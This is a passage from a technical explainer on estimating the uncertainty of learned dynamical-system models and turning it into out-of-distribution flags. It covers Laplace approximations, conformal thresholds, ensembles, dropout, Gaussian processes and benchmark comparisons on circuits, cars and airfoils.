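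### Gradients in a model with memory

The gradient is harder to compute for a state-space model than for the cubic, because a weight affects the output at step k through every earlier state and the gradient has to include all of these effects. Backpropagation, the usual method, works backwards from one output to the start of the sequence. It takes one step for the first output, two for the second and so on, so repeating it for all N outputs takes about N²/2 steps. For the 10,000 samples in Forgione and Piga's training data, that is 50 million steps.

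A recursion from the 2022 paper on adapting networks avoids the repetition. Let s(k) be the sensitivity of the state, the matrix of derivatives of x(k) with respect to the weights. Differentiating the state equation gives

s(k+1) = F_x s(k) + F_θ

and differentiating the output equation gives the gradient

g(k)ᵀ = G_x s(k) + G_θ

F_x and F_θ are the derivatives of F with respect to the state and the weights at step k, and G_x and G_θ are the same derivatives of G. The first term of the recursion carries forward the weights' effect on earlier states, and the second adds their direct effect on the current step. The computer updates s alongside x in a single forward pass, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to N.

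In the toy room, let the heat-loss constant c = 0.01 be the only uncertain weight, with 20 °C inside, 0 °C outside and the heating off. The recursion becomes

s(k+1) = (1 − c) · s(k) + (T(k) − x(k))

The sensitivity starts at s(0) = 0 and is −20 after the first step. The room is then at 19.8 °C, so the second step gives 0.99 · (−20) − 19.8 = −39.6. After 40 steps, or ten hours, the sensitivity is −541. If the standard deviation of c is 0.0005, the epistemic standard deviation of the predicted temperature is 0.01 °C after 15 minutes and 0.27 °C after ten hours.

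Forgione and Piga's network has 385 weights, so P has 385 rows and columns. Computing P took 44 seconds with the recursion and 465 seconds with repeated backpropagation. Training took 873 seconds, so the recursion cuts this extra time from about half the training time to a twentieth.

The same recursion gives J for a new sequence. Olucha and colleagues used it in a model with 168 weights that replaces a simulation of six masses joined by springs and dampers. On a laptop, training took about 51 seconds and computing P took about one second. Predicting 3,460 steps and their uncertainty then took 0.29 seconds, which is fast enough to compare many candidate inputs.

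### One valley among several

The Laplace approximation describes the weights around a single minimum of L, but L may have several. Ignoring the others is harmless if they give the same prediction for every input, as happens when two hidden units of a network are swapped along with their connections. But the variance can be too small if other weights fit the recordings equally well and give different predictions for new inputs. For example, suppose the model is y = sin(w·u) and every training input is a whole number. The weights w = 1 and w = 1 + 2π then fit equally well, but at u = 0.5 they predict 0.48 and −0.48. With plenty of data, a Laplace approximation around w = 1 gives a small variance at u = 0.5 because it covers only values of w close to 1.

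In *Variational meta-learning inference for low dimensional neural system identification*, Rufolo, Piga and Forgione (2026) discuss the Bouc-Wen model of hysteresis, in which force depends on the history of the movement. Several combinations of its parameters can produce nearly the same curve of force against displacement, and they are harder to distinguish when recordings are short or cover a narrow range of frequencies. Rufolo and colleagues warn that a single Gaussian may then understate the uncertainty. They propose fitting the model from several starting points and combining the Laplace approximations around each result. Their coverage test used recordings long enough to single out one solution, so it doesn't measure how much a single Gaussian understates the uncertainty when several solutions fit.

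Other recent work openly accepts this restriction. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) treats the result as a pragmatic local estimate around one trained solution. *Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), a review of methods for vibrating structures, lists scarce data and multiple optima among the situations where the approximation performs poorly. Forgione and Piga suggest sampling the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which doesn't assume a single peak, but they consider it challenging to scale to large networks.

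### The missing second derivatives

The Gauss-Newton approximation drops a sum in which each residual is multiplied by the second derivatives of the prediction. This sum is zero for the cubic, which is linear in a and b. Forgione and Piga expect it to be small for a well-trained network too, because the residuals resemble measurement noise, which has no systematic relation to the second derivatives. Olucha and colleagues make the same argument. This argument is weaker for a model that can't reproduce the system's behavior, because its residuals have a pattern.

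Dropping the sum also prevents negative variances. Faller and Martin (2026), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, point out that training usually stops at a saddle point, where L curves downwards in some directions, rather than at a minimum. The exact Hessian would then imply negative variances. The Gauss-Newton matrix cannot, because its curvature in any direction v is τ|v|² + β Σ (g(k)ᵀv)², a sum of squares. *laplax* (2025), a paper on software for Laplace approximations, notes that this holds for any weights, including those of a network whose training stopped early. The variances may still be inaccurate.

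Two recent methods avoid the approximation by treating fewer weights as uncertain. Rufolo and colleagues first train on many related systems and learn a small set of coordinates that describes how the weights differ between systems. For a new system, they estimate only those coordinates, so they can calculate and invert the exact Hessian. *Laplace Approximation For Tensor Train Kernel Machines In System Identification* (Saiapin and Batselier, 2025) divides the model's weights into blocks and treats only one block as uncertain. The model is linear in each block when the others stay fixed, so the optimum for the uncertain block can be found exactly and the dropped sum is zero. However, the variance leaves out any error in the other blocks.

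### When the tangent is too straight

The formula J P Jᵀ assumes that predictions change in proportion to the weights. In the toy room, this works well when the heat-loss constant c is known to within 0.0005. If the standard deviation of c is 0.005, half of its value, the linear approximation gives an epistemic standard deviation of 2.7 °C after ten hours. Lowering c by 0.005 makes the predicted room 3.0 °C warmer, and raising it by 0.005 makes it 2.5 °C cooler. The approximation is therefore least accurate where the weights are least certain, which includes many of the cases that a detector should flag. Some error in the size of a large variance is acceptable for flagging, but it matters more for an interval that should contain a stated share of outputs.

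An alternative is to draw many sets of weights from the Gaussian and run the full network with each. Faller and Martin recall that the Laplace approximation tended to underfit when used without the tangent, which led researchers to develop the linearized version. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian of the linearized model, so running the full network with weights drawn from P mixes two different models.

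Olucha and colleagues keep both the tangent and the Gauss-Newton matrix. They tested their model on higher frequencies than those in the training data and on a sudden step in the force. FIT fell from 96% on the training input to 87%, and the intervals widened when the errors grew. This is encouraging, but the evidence is from plots of one simulated system, and they name a more accurate predictive distribution as future work.

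### Large networks

P has one row and one column for each model weight. For a network with a million weights, it would have a trillion entries and take up eight terabytes in double precision. Large networks therefore need a smaller substitute, such as the diagonal of P, a matrix for only the last layer's weights, or a matrix for a limited number of directions in which the weights may vary (a subspace).

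Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix discards the information that errors in different weights cancel. In the cubic example, this would raise the standard deviation from 0.014 to 0.057 at the familiar input, u = 1, but only from 0.267 to 0.346 at the unfamiliar input, u = 2. The unfamiliar input would then have six times the uncertainty of the familiar one, compared with nineteen times under the full matrix.

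Faller and Martin derive the subspace that best preserves the predictive covariance for a given set of inputs. In their experiments, a subspace with less than 1% as many dimensions as the network has weights could closely match the full calculation. Finding the best subspace usually requires the matrix that is too large to compute, so they also provide a practical approximation. For a detector, the choice of inputs matters as much as the number of directions, because a subspace chosen to reproduce the variance on familiar inputs may leave out a direction that affects the variance only on unfamiliar ones.

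### Setting the two precisions

β and τ affect the epistemic term as well as the noise term. If the engineer enters a noise standard deviation of 0.2 in the cubic example when the true value is 0.1, every epistemic standard deviation doubles, and so does the surprise index. The order of the inputs stays the same. τ matters most in directions that the recordings barely cover, because there the prior supplies most of the variance. The score of a very unfamiliar input can therefore depend heavily on a setting that the data say little about.

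Engineers can choose these values or estimate them. Olucha and colleagues set them by hand. Their model is linear at each moment, with coefficients that vary with the state and input, so they could give the prior some physical meaning by centring its fixed linear part on a simpler model already fitted to the same data. Forgione and Piga's prior centres every weight on zero. Saiapin and Batselier estimate both precisions during training, which was up to 65 times faster than choosing them by cross-validation. Any change to β or τ alters the scale of the surprise index, so a threshold chosen under the old values no longer applies.

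## Turning the score into a flag

Turning the surprise index, which is a percentage, into a yes-or-no flag requires a threshold. Forgione and Piga's experiment suggests that the index rises as predictions get worse, but it doesn't establish what the threshold should be. An engineer can find one by scoring sequences known to be familiar.

### The 2023 test

Forgione and Piga tested the index on a simulated Wiener-Hammerstein electronic circuit, which has a linear filter, a fixed nonlinear curve and a second linear filter. The simulated circuit resembles a real one used as a benchmark since 2009. They used a simulation so they could easily generate data from different regimes.

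The training input was a multisine (a sum of sine waves) with equal power at all frequencies up to 2 kHz and a standard deviation of 0.4 V. Its 10,000 samples lasted about a fifth of a second. The output included noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 V. After training their 385-weight model, Forgione and Piga ran it on four new multisines and compared its rollouts with the circuit's outputs.

| Test signal | Surprise index | FIT | Coverage of 99.7% intervals |
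|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 0.4 V, 0–2 kHz (as in training) | 0.33% | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| 2: 0.4 V, 1–2 kHz | 0.43% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| 3: 0.8 V, 0–2 kHz | 2.10% | 93.9% | 96.1% |
| 4: 0.4 V, 0–10 kHz | 4.03% | 87.8% | 80.6% |

The index rose each time FIT fell. With only four signals, a score unrelated to the errors would produce this order one time in 24, so the fivefold jump in the index from signal 2 to signal 3 is better evidence. Within signal 3, the intervals widened and the errors grew when the voltages were larger than in training.

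Signal 2 lacks the lower half of the training frequencies, but the model predicted it almost as well as signal 1, and the index barely changed. This is the right result if the index is meant to warn of bad predictions rather than unusual inputs.

Signal 4 stood out even though its intervals were badly calibrated. Almost one in five true outputs fell outside the intervals, when only three in a thousand should have. If the errors followed a bell curve, the intervals would have needed to be about 2.3 times as wide. But the index was twelve times as high on signal 4 as on signal 1, so it still gave a warning despite the understated uncertainty. An engineer could use the index to reject signal 4, but shouldn't use the intervals as a safety margin for it.

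The test has no threshold and therefore no false-alarm rate. Any cut-off between 0.43% and 2.10% separates the first two signals from the last two, but two well-predicted signals are too few to estimate how often others would exceed it. It is also not obvious that signal 3 should be flagged, since some users would accept a FIT of 93.9%.

Forgione and Piga also didn't compare the index with a rival detector. Simple checks on the input might have done as well, because signal 3 is twice as strong as the training input and four fifths of signal 4's power lies above 2 kHz, where the training input had none. The simulation also leaves out disturbances that a real circuit would add. Forgione and Piga call the work preliminary and ask for shared benchmarks and performance measures.

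Later work has used the variance behind the surprise index more than the index itself. Olucha and colleagues compute the same variance for their simulated masses and springs, but they don't compute a surprise index or set a threshold. They cite a 2025 follow-up by Dehkordi, Forgione and Piga on experiment design and predictive control. The four signals still seem to be the main test of the index as a detector.

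*Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* (2023) also uses the name "surprise index", but for an unrelated quantity, the total probability of all events less likely than the one observed. This quantity resembles a p-value, and it can't give a warning beforehand because it requires an observation.

### A threshold from familiar sequences

Because the index's scale depends on β and τ, each model needs its own threshold. An engineer can set one as follows:

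1. Set aside some input sequences from ordinary operation that played no part in training.
2. Run the model on each and compute its index.
3. Sort the scores and choose one near the top as the threshold.
4. Flag any new sequence that scores higher.

Suppose the threshold is the highest score among 19 held-out sequences. A new familiar sequence adds a 20th score. If the 20 scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, each has the same chance of being the highest. The new sequence triggers a flag only if its score is the highest, so the false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

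This is the argument behind conformal prediction, which statisticians mainly use to build prediction intervals. It assumes nothing about the shape of the score distribution. It still works if the model's uncertainty is too small by a factor of ten, because the held-out scores are too small by the same factor.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, give the general rule and apply it to world models for robots. With n held-out scores and a desired acceptance rate α for familiar cases, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

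k = ⌈(n + 1) · α⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 19 and α = 0.95, k is 19, the maximum. For n = 18, k is still 19, but there is no nineteenth score. The rule then sets the threshold to infinity and the detector never raises a flag. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 sequences. That many recordings as long as the circuit's training set would take 20 seconds, but 99 nights in the heated room would take most of a winter.

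The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of sequences the engineer might have held out, and the rate for a particular set can be higher. If the sequences are independent, a threshold set at the highest of 19 scores has about a one in seven chance of giving a false-alarm rate above 10%. With 199 sequences and the threshold set at the 190th smallest score, the average is still 5%, but that chance falls below 1%.

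As with UNISafe's threshold, none of this guarantees that the detector will catch anything. A detector that ignored the model and flagged 5% of sequences at random would have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would also catch only 5% of unfamiliar sequences. Yu and colleagues stress that reliable detection depends on whether the score responds to unfamiliar inputs. *Structure-preserving variational neural fields* (2026), a paper on fast learned models of physical conservation laws, likewise notes that standard conformal prediction is not in itself an OOD detector. It recommends adding a physically meaningful measure of the distance between new scenarios and the training data.

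### Overlapping windows and drifting scores

Engineers often have only one long recording, and cutting it into overlapping windows can cause too many false alarms, because neighbouring windows share most of their samples and have nearly the same score. In the extreme case, 19 windows from one night all have the same score and amount to a single observation. A new night's score is as likely to be above that value as below it, so the false-alarm rate could be 50% instead of 5%.

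Separate nights are better, but consecutive nights still resemble each other, and a threshold set in November may not suit January. Choosing the held-out nights at random from a whole winter helps, as long as the nights to be judged come from similar winters.

The false-alarm rate also depends on whether the engineer counts steps or runs. In the heated room, a ten-hour night has 40 steps. If each step had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 87% of ordinary nights would include at least one. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025), which uses a learned predictor to tune safety constraints, therefore sets its target for whole trajectories. The detector must have a stated probability of accepting every input in a familiar run. An engineer can achieve this by recording the highest step score of each held-out run and applying the conformal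 rule to those maxima.

Scores can also drift within a run when nothing is wrong. In the toy room, the epistemic standard deviation grew from 0.01 °C to 0.27 °C over ten hours. Suppose every familiar night follows this curve, and an engineer pools the steps of all nights and flags the top 5%. This would raise false alarms in the last two steps of every familiar night and miss a score that was unusually high for the first hour.

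Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much drift can distort a test. They compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments, with faults that began a third of the way through a run. As a control, they labelled the same part of fault-free runs as faulty. Eight detectors still appeared to tell that part from the rest. Many of these detectors compare predictions with observed states, but drift distorts an output-free score in the same way.

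When testing a detector, the remedy is to compare each score with the score at the same time step in a fault-free run with the same random seed. In an earlier benchmark by Mittag and colleagues, based on a simulated moon landing, this reduced one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. They attribute the difference mainly to drift.

A similar correction works in operation. At each time step, their detector subtracts the mean score of fault-free runs and divides by their standard deviation. In the room, this means comparing the uncertainty at 3 a.m. with that at the same hour on the held-out nights. If all the nights start at the same hour and come from the same conditions, those scores are exchangeable again.

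Planning adds a difficulty because a planner doesn't draw its inputs at random from past operation. An operator who searches a thousand heating plans for the cheapest may choose one unlike any recorded night. Yu and colleagues point out that the conformal guarantee doesn't automatically extend to rollouts under a changed policy, so the 5% isn't guaranteed for plans that an optimizer selects.

### How many flags are right

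Even with a correct threshold, most flags can be false alarms if unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 2% of cases are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 90% of those and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 cases:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Familiar | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flags (27%) are correct. The false alarms outnumber the correct flags because they come from a group 49 times as large.

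Whether 27% is good enough depends on how much work or disruption each flag causes. If the cases are designs for the ten-hour solver described earlier, checking the 67 flagged ones takes 670 hours and lowers the share of unfamiliar designs among the unchecked ones from 2% to 0.2%. If a robot halts at every flag, nearly three in four halts are unnecessary, and people may start to ignore the alarm.

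Lowering the false-alarm rate helps more than raising the detection rate. Catching all 20 unfamiliar cases would raise the share of correct flags only to 29%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would raise it to 65%. But cutting the false-alarm rate requires a higher threshold, which usually means missing more unfamiliar cases.

Detectors often look better in tests than in use, because unfamiliar cases are far more common in tests. For example, two of Forgione and Piga's four signals took the model outside its training range. If half of all cases were unfamiliar, 95% of the flags from the detector in the table would be correct. An engineer should therefore estimate how rare unfamiliar cases are in operation before deciding how to respond to a flag.

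### Small outputs and short excursions

Because the surprise index is relative to the predicted output, a small output can raise it even when the uncertainty is small. In the cubic example, the index is 1.6% at u = 1, a training input. At u = 0.1, the epistemic standard deviation is about a quarter as large, but the predicted output is nine times smaller, so the index rises to 3.8%. A threshold of 3% would flag u = 0.1 but not u = 1, even though the prediction at u = 0.1 is more certain in absolute terms.

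The same effect contributed to the result for signal 4. Its power covers a band five times as wide as signal 1's, and the circuit passes little above 2 kHz. Forgione and Piga's filter coefficients imply that the output was less than half as large as for signal 1, which alone doubles the index. In volts, the uncertainty rose less than sixfold. For signal 3, the output nearly doubled, so the uncertainty in volts rose more than tenfold.

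An index in volts would therefore have ranked signal 3 above signal 4. The model's errors in volts follow the same order, and the error on signal 3 is about twice as large. The published index and FIT agree on the opposite order partly because both are relative to the size of the output. An engineer who needs a voltage to stay within a fixed limit should divide the uncertainty by a constant, such as the standard deviation of the training outputs. The relative index suits someone who cares about percentage errors.

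Summing over the whole sequence can also hide a brief problem. Take a sequence of 10,000 samples with a predicted output of constant size. The uncertainty is 0.33% of the output for 9,900 samples and jumps to 10% for the other 100. The index is

0.99 · 0.33% + 0.01 · 10% = 0.43%

which equals the index of signal 2, a signal that the model predicted well. Yet for those 100 samples the uncertainty is 30 times its usual value, and a short voltage peak may be exactly what damages a component.

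To catch such a peak, the engineer can compute the index over short windows and keep the highest value. With windows of 100 samples, an excursion that fills one window scores 10%. A longer sequence contains more windows, so it is more likely to produce a high value by chance. The threshold must therefore come from held-out sequences of the same length, each scored by its highest window value.

Very short windows make detection less reliable when the score is noisy. Mittag and colleagues average their score over the last 20 steps. In tests with faults of medium severity, this raised AUROC by 0.040 compared with single steps, while the correction for drift added 0.009. But averaging delays the alarm, because a new fault at first affects only one of the 20 values. In the heated room, 20 steps last five hours. The delay doesn't arise when an operator checks a plan before running it, because the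 model predicts the whole sequence at once.

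## Ensembles, dropout and Gaussian processes as sources of the uncertainty

The surprise index needs an epistemic standard deviation for every predicted output, and the Laplace approximation is one way to get it. An engineer can also train several models and compare their predictions, randomly disturb a single model, or measure how far an input lies from the training data. The resulting standard deviation can go straight into the index, with a threshold set from familiar sequences as before. The methods differ in how much computation they need and in why they give high values on unfamiliar inputs.

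### Ensembles

An ensemble consists of M models with the same structure, trained separately from different random starting weights. For a new input sequence, each member runs its own rollout. If ŷₘ(k) is member m's prediction for step k, then

μ(k) = (1/M) · Σ ŷₘ(k)

v(k) = (1/M) · Σ (ŷₘ(k) − μ(k))²

The mean μ is the ensemble's prediction, and the disagreement v among its members serves as the epistemic variance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same formula for models that predict an agent's next state.

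Suppose five networks learned to model the toy room using data from nights no colder than −10 °C. Each now predicts the room's temperature after an hour without heating, starting from 20 °C.

| Outdoor temperature | Five predictions (°C) | Mean (°C) | Variance | Standard deviation (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 19.3, 19.4, 19.4, 19.5, 19.4 | 19.4 | 0.004 | 0.06 |
| −20 °C | 17.6, 18.4, 18.9, 18.1, 19.0 | 18.4 | 0.268 | 0.52 |

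Dividing by the mean gives an index of 0.3% on the mild night and 2.8% on the cold one. The room's true equation also gives 18.4 °C on the cold night, so the average happens to be right. But an engineer who trained only one network might have got the one whose prediction is 0.8 °C too low.

If each member also predicts a noise variance, the average of those variances is the aleatoric part of the predictive variance (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*). Adding a noise variance of 0.01 brings the total predictive variance on the cold night to 0.278.

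Ensemble members tend to disagree more on unfamiliar inputs because training makes them agree only where there is data. In *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024) traced this inside ten networks that imitate a solver for the heat equation. The networks' internal values differed even on familiar inputs, and only the last layer brought them to the same answer. When heat spread faster than in any training case, the last layer no longer removed these differences, so the networks' outputs differed too.

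On that test, the ensemble's interval contained the true solution. Dropout, a Laplace approximation of the last layer and a network that predicts its own variance all gave narrow intervals around wrong solutions. Mouli and colleagues used a measure that is near 0 when uncertainty follows the errors and near 1 when the two are unrelated. The ensemble scored 0.05 and the others about 0.8. Mouli and colleagues attribute the difference to the ensemble having several distinct solutions, whereas the Laplace method explores only the area around one.

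An ensemble of M models takes M times the training, storage and run-time computation of a single model. Gillis and Trappenberg report that five members are common and that further ones add little. For Forgione and Piga's circuit model, four more members would add 58 minutes of training, while computing the Laplace matrix takes under a minute. The extra training is practical for a small model but not for one that takes weeks to train.

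Mouli and colleagues reduce the computation an ensemble needs by giving one network several output layers and rewarding differences between the layers' weights during training. The uncertainty was about as informative as a full ensemble's, and for a similar amount of computation the squared error was 49 to 80% lower. However, sharing weights can make the uncertainty less useful. Gillis and Trappenberg cite evidence that the members of a BatchEnsemble, which share almost all their weights, make nearly identical predictions and detect unfamiliar inputs poorly.

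An ensemble whose members differ only in their starting weights can miss some sources of uncertainty, because all the members learn from the same recordings. Yen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Epistemic Uncertainty in Neural Operators*, trained about 46,000 surrogates for differential equations, varying the starting weights, the training sets and the points at which they sampled the outputs. They found that varying only the starting weights could understate the uncertainty. Even ensembles that described the average error well could be unreliable for individual inputs, which a detector has to judge.

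Disagreement can also be high in unfamiliar situations without showing which predictions there are worst. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.68 in situations typical of the task, but 0.03 in situations reached by random actions.

### Dropout

Dropout switches off each unit of a network with probability p during training, choosing afresh each time, and multiplies the outputs of the remaining units by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average signal unchanged. It was designed to prevent overfitting. To estimate uncertainty, the engineer leaves dropout on after training and runs the same input through the network S times. The mean of the S outputs is the prediction, and their variance is the epistemic variance. For a rollout, each pass should keep the same units off from start to finish, so that it represents one plausible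 model.

A simple case shows what this variance measures. Suppose dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, whose units make contributions c₁, c₂ and so on to the output. The variance over many passes is

v = p/(1 − p) · Σ cᵢ²

With a dropout rate of p = 0.1, if two units each contribute 0.5 °C to a predicted temperature drop of 1 °C, the standard deviation is 0.24 °C. If they contribute 2.5 °C and −1.5 °C instead, it is 0.97 °C. The spread is large where big contributions cancel, which may happen more often outside the training range. But the formula does not include any comparison with the training data, and raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 makes every standard deviation 1.5 times as large.

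Concrete dropout removes the need to choose the dropout rate p by hand. It replaces the on-off switch with a smooth approximation, so training can adjust a separate rate for each layer along with the weights.

Dropout needs only one training run, but many passes for each prediction. *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual number as between 10 and 1,000. In the paper's test on flow through a porous material, dropout took about 10 minutes to train and one minute to run the passes, while an ensemble took over 100 minutes to train.

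Random switching throughout a network can also distort its predictions. Song and colleagues therefore disturb only the trained network's first layer, which prepares the input. On 100 car shapes unlike the training shapes, their method raised coverage from 78% with ordinary dropout to 95%, with slightly narrower intervals. On the porous material, coverage was already 99%, and their intervals were wider than those of ordinary dropout or the ensemble.

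Ensembles don't always give better uncertainty intervals than dropout. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (Chavare, 2026) compared a ten-member ensemble with concrete dropout on the crash of a steel bumper beam. The ensemble was more accurate, with an average error of 2.9% against 4.5%, but its intervals of two standard deviations contained only 42% of the true values, because most members shared the same error. The dropout intervals contained all of them. The five held-out runs came from the same set of simulations as the training data, so the comparison tests the width of the intervals but not whether either method can detect unfamiliar designs.

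### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts an output from its similarity to recorded ones. The engineer chooses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that gives the covariance between the outputs at two inputs and usually falls as the inputs move apart. For a system model, x may hold the latest inputs and outputs, or the process may replace F or G in the state-space equations, as *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) describes. The epistemic variance at a new input x\* is

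v(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − qᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ q

K holds the kernel values for every pair of training inputs, q holds those between x\* and each training input, and σ² is the noise variance. The first term is the variance without any data. The second is the reduction due to the recordings, and this reduction vanishes if x\* resembles none of them. The linearized Laplace variance has the same form, with a kernel that compares gradients instead of inputs.

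Suppose the only recording is noise-free and was made at −10 °C outdoors. If the standard deviation before any data is 1 °C and the kernel is exp(−d²/50) for two outdoor temperatures d degrees apart, then the variance at an outdoor temperature d degrees from −10 °C is 1 − exp(−d²/25).

| Outdoor temperature | Distance from the recording | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −11 °C | 1 °C | 0.20 °C |
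| −15 °C | 5 °C | 0.80 °C |
| −20 °C | 10 °C | 0.99 °C |
| −40 °C | 30 °C | 1.00 °C |

In a Gaussian process, unlike in ensembles or dropout, the rise in uncertainty with distance from the training data follows directly from the formula. The uncertainty levels off at the value it had before the model saw any data, so −20 °C and −40 °C get almost the same score even if the error is far larger at −40 °C.

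Training an exact Gaussian process takes time proportional to N³ for N recordings, so doubling the data makes training take eight times as long. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends the method for up to about 1,000 examples and 10 to 20 input variables, particularly when each example needs a computationally demanding simulation. Larger problems need an approximation that summarizes the data with a smaller set of representative points. *A Hybrid PEM-GP Framework for Uncertainty-Aware System Identification of Quadcopters* (2026) instead uses a linear model to predict most of the drone's motion, so the Gaussian process only has to learn the remainder.

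### Distance between learned features

Distances between raw inputs are not very informative when an input is a camera image or a car body described by hundreds of thousands of points. A common remedy is to have a neural network turn each input into a short list of numbers, called features, and apply the kernel to those. Training adjusts the network and the Gaussian process together, and a single pass then gives both the prediction and its variance.

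The score now depends on which differences between inputs the network preserves. Suppose a room model learned only from nights, when the sunshine input was always zero. A penalty on large weights would shrink the weights on that input towards zero, since they never affected the fit. A sunny afternoon would then have nearly the same features as a night, and the variance would stay low. This is called feature collapse, in which different inputs end up with nearly identical features.

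*Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes* (2026) counters the problem by limiting how strongly the network can react to a change in its input. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits how much the network can either stretch or shrink distances, in a model that predicts an agent's next state. Gillis and Trappenberg report that a related method detects as well as an ensemble with close to the computation of a single pass. They also cite a warning that the reliability of such single-pass scores varies with the network's structure and training.

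### Evidential networks

An evidential network, proposed in *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019), also needs only one pass. It outputs the parameters of a distribution over the possible means and variances of the prediction. One parameter acts as a count of supporting observations, and the epistemic variance is the expected noise variance divided by that count. With an expected noise variance of 0.01, a count of 100 gives an epistemic variance of 0.0001, and a count of 0.5 gives 0.02.

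However, the count is a network output, and training on familiar data doesn't force it to fall on unfamiliar data. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) calls the method a heuristic rather than an exact calculation of uncertainty. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) concludes that the size of the epistemic uncertainty has no quantitative meaning, but that ranking inputs by it may still help to detect unfamiliar ones. A threshold set from the uncertainty on familiar sequences needs only this ranking.

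### Fastbacks, notchbacks and estates

The fastback example in NVIDIA's software guide mapped the uncertainty but not the errors. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues at NVIDIA measured both in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026). They trained models of the air pressure and friction on car bodies using 3,252 fastbacks and tested them on 100 fastbacks, 100 notchbacks and 100 estates. All the models used the same network design. The ensemble had five members, concrete dropout used 20 passes, and the Gaussian process worked on learned features.

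The Gaussian process supplied two scores. The first was its epistemic variance, and the second was that variance plus a learned estimate of the remaining error. The simulations contain no noise, so this estimate represents what the model fails to reproduce.

Three measures assessed the scores. AUROC used each car's average uncertainty to separate a new body style from fastbacks. Rank correlation compared uncertainty with error from point to point on the same car. The growth ratio compared how much the two rose on a new body style:

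growth ratio = (σ_new / σ_familiar) / (error_new / error_familiar)

σ is the average predicted standard deviation and the error is the root-mean-square error, both for pressure. A ratio of 1 means that uncertainty grew in proportion to error, and a lower ratio means that it grew less than that. In the table, N stands for notchbacks and E for estates.

| Score | AUROC, N | AUROC, E | Rank correlation, N | Rank correlation, E | Growth ratio, N | Growth ratio, E |
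|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, total | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Gaussian process, epistemic | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Ensemble | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.82 |

No score distinguished notchbacks from fastbacks. This matters little if the concern is error, because the pressure error was only 4 to 5% higher on notchbacks than on fastbacks. On estates it was 18 to 35% higher, and every score distinguished them from fastbacks better than chance.

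The ranking of the methods depends on the measure. The ensemble was clearly the best at flagging estates, but the total variance of the Gaussian process was the best guide to where on a car the errors were. On estates, dropout had the highest growth ratio but the lowest AUROC, while the ensemble had the lowest growth ratio and the highest AUROC.

The growth ratio can be misleading because it is also higher when a model's error grows little. On estates, dropout's error rose by 18% and its uncertainty by 3%. An uncertainty score that never changed would have given that model a ratio of 0.85, only slightly below the actual 0.87. The ensemble's error rose by 35% and its uncertainty by 11%, and a constant score would have given it a ratio of 0.74. The ensemble's uncertainty therefore responded more, despite its lower ratio.

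The three methods ranked differently again on interval width. On fastbacks, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained 90% of true values for the Gaussian process, 68% for the ensemble and 51% for dropout. Dropout therefore had the narrowest intervals relative to its errors, the opposite of Chavare's result. Tangsali and colleagues then rescaled the standard deviations using 100 other fastbacks, which raised coverage to about 95% for all three methods. On estates, the rescaled intervals contained 95% of true values for the ensemble, 93% for dropout and 91% for the Gaussian process. Rescaling can't change AUROC or the growth ratio if it multiplies every score by the same factor.

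Sending the cars with the most uncertain predictions to the slow simulator only modestly reduced the error on the rest, and the differences between methods were mostly too small to rank them.

### Airfoils beyond the trained angles

The second test changed a continuous quantity, the angle at which air meets a wing section. The training cases covered angles from −2.5° to 12.5°, and the 196 unfamiliar cases extended about 2.5° beyond each end. Tangsali and colleagues did not train an ensemble for this test.

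| Score | AUROC | Rank correlation | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, total | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Gaussian process, epistemic | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

The epistemic variance was the better flag here, whereas the total variance had been better on the estates, so it makes sense to test both when both are available. All the growth ratios were lower than on the cars, which means that uncertainty fell further behind the error.

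Dropout again had the highest growth ratio and the lowest AUROC. Its average relative error was 18% on familiar angles and 19% outside the trained range, compared with 9% and 15% for the Gaussian process. The Gaussian process was both more accurate and better at detection here, but its accuracy also fell more outside the trained range.

### A molecular flow under growing shifts

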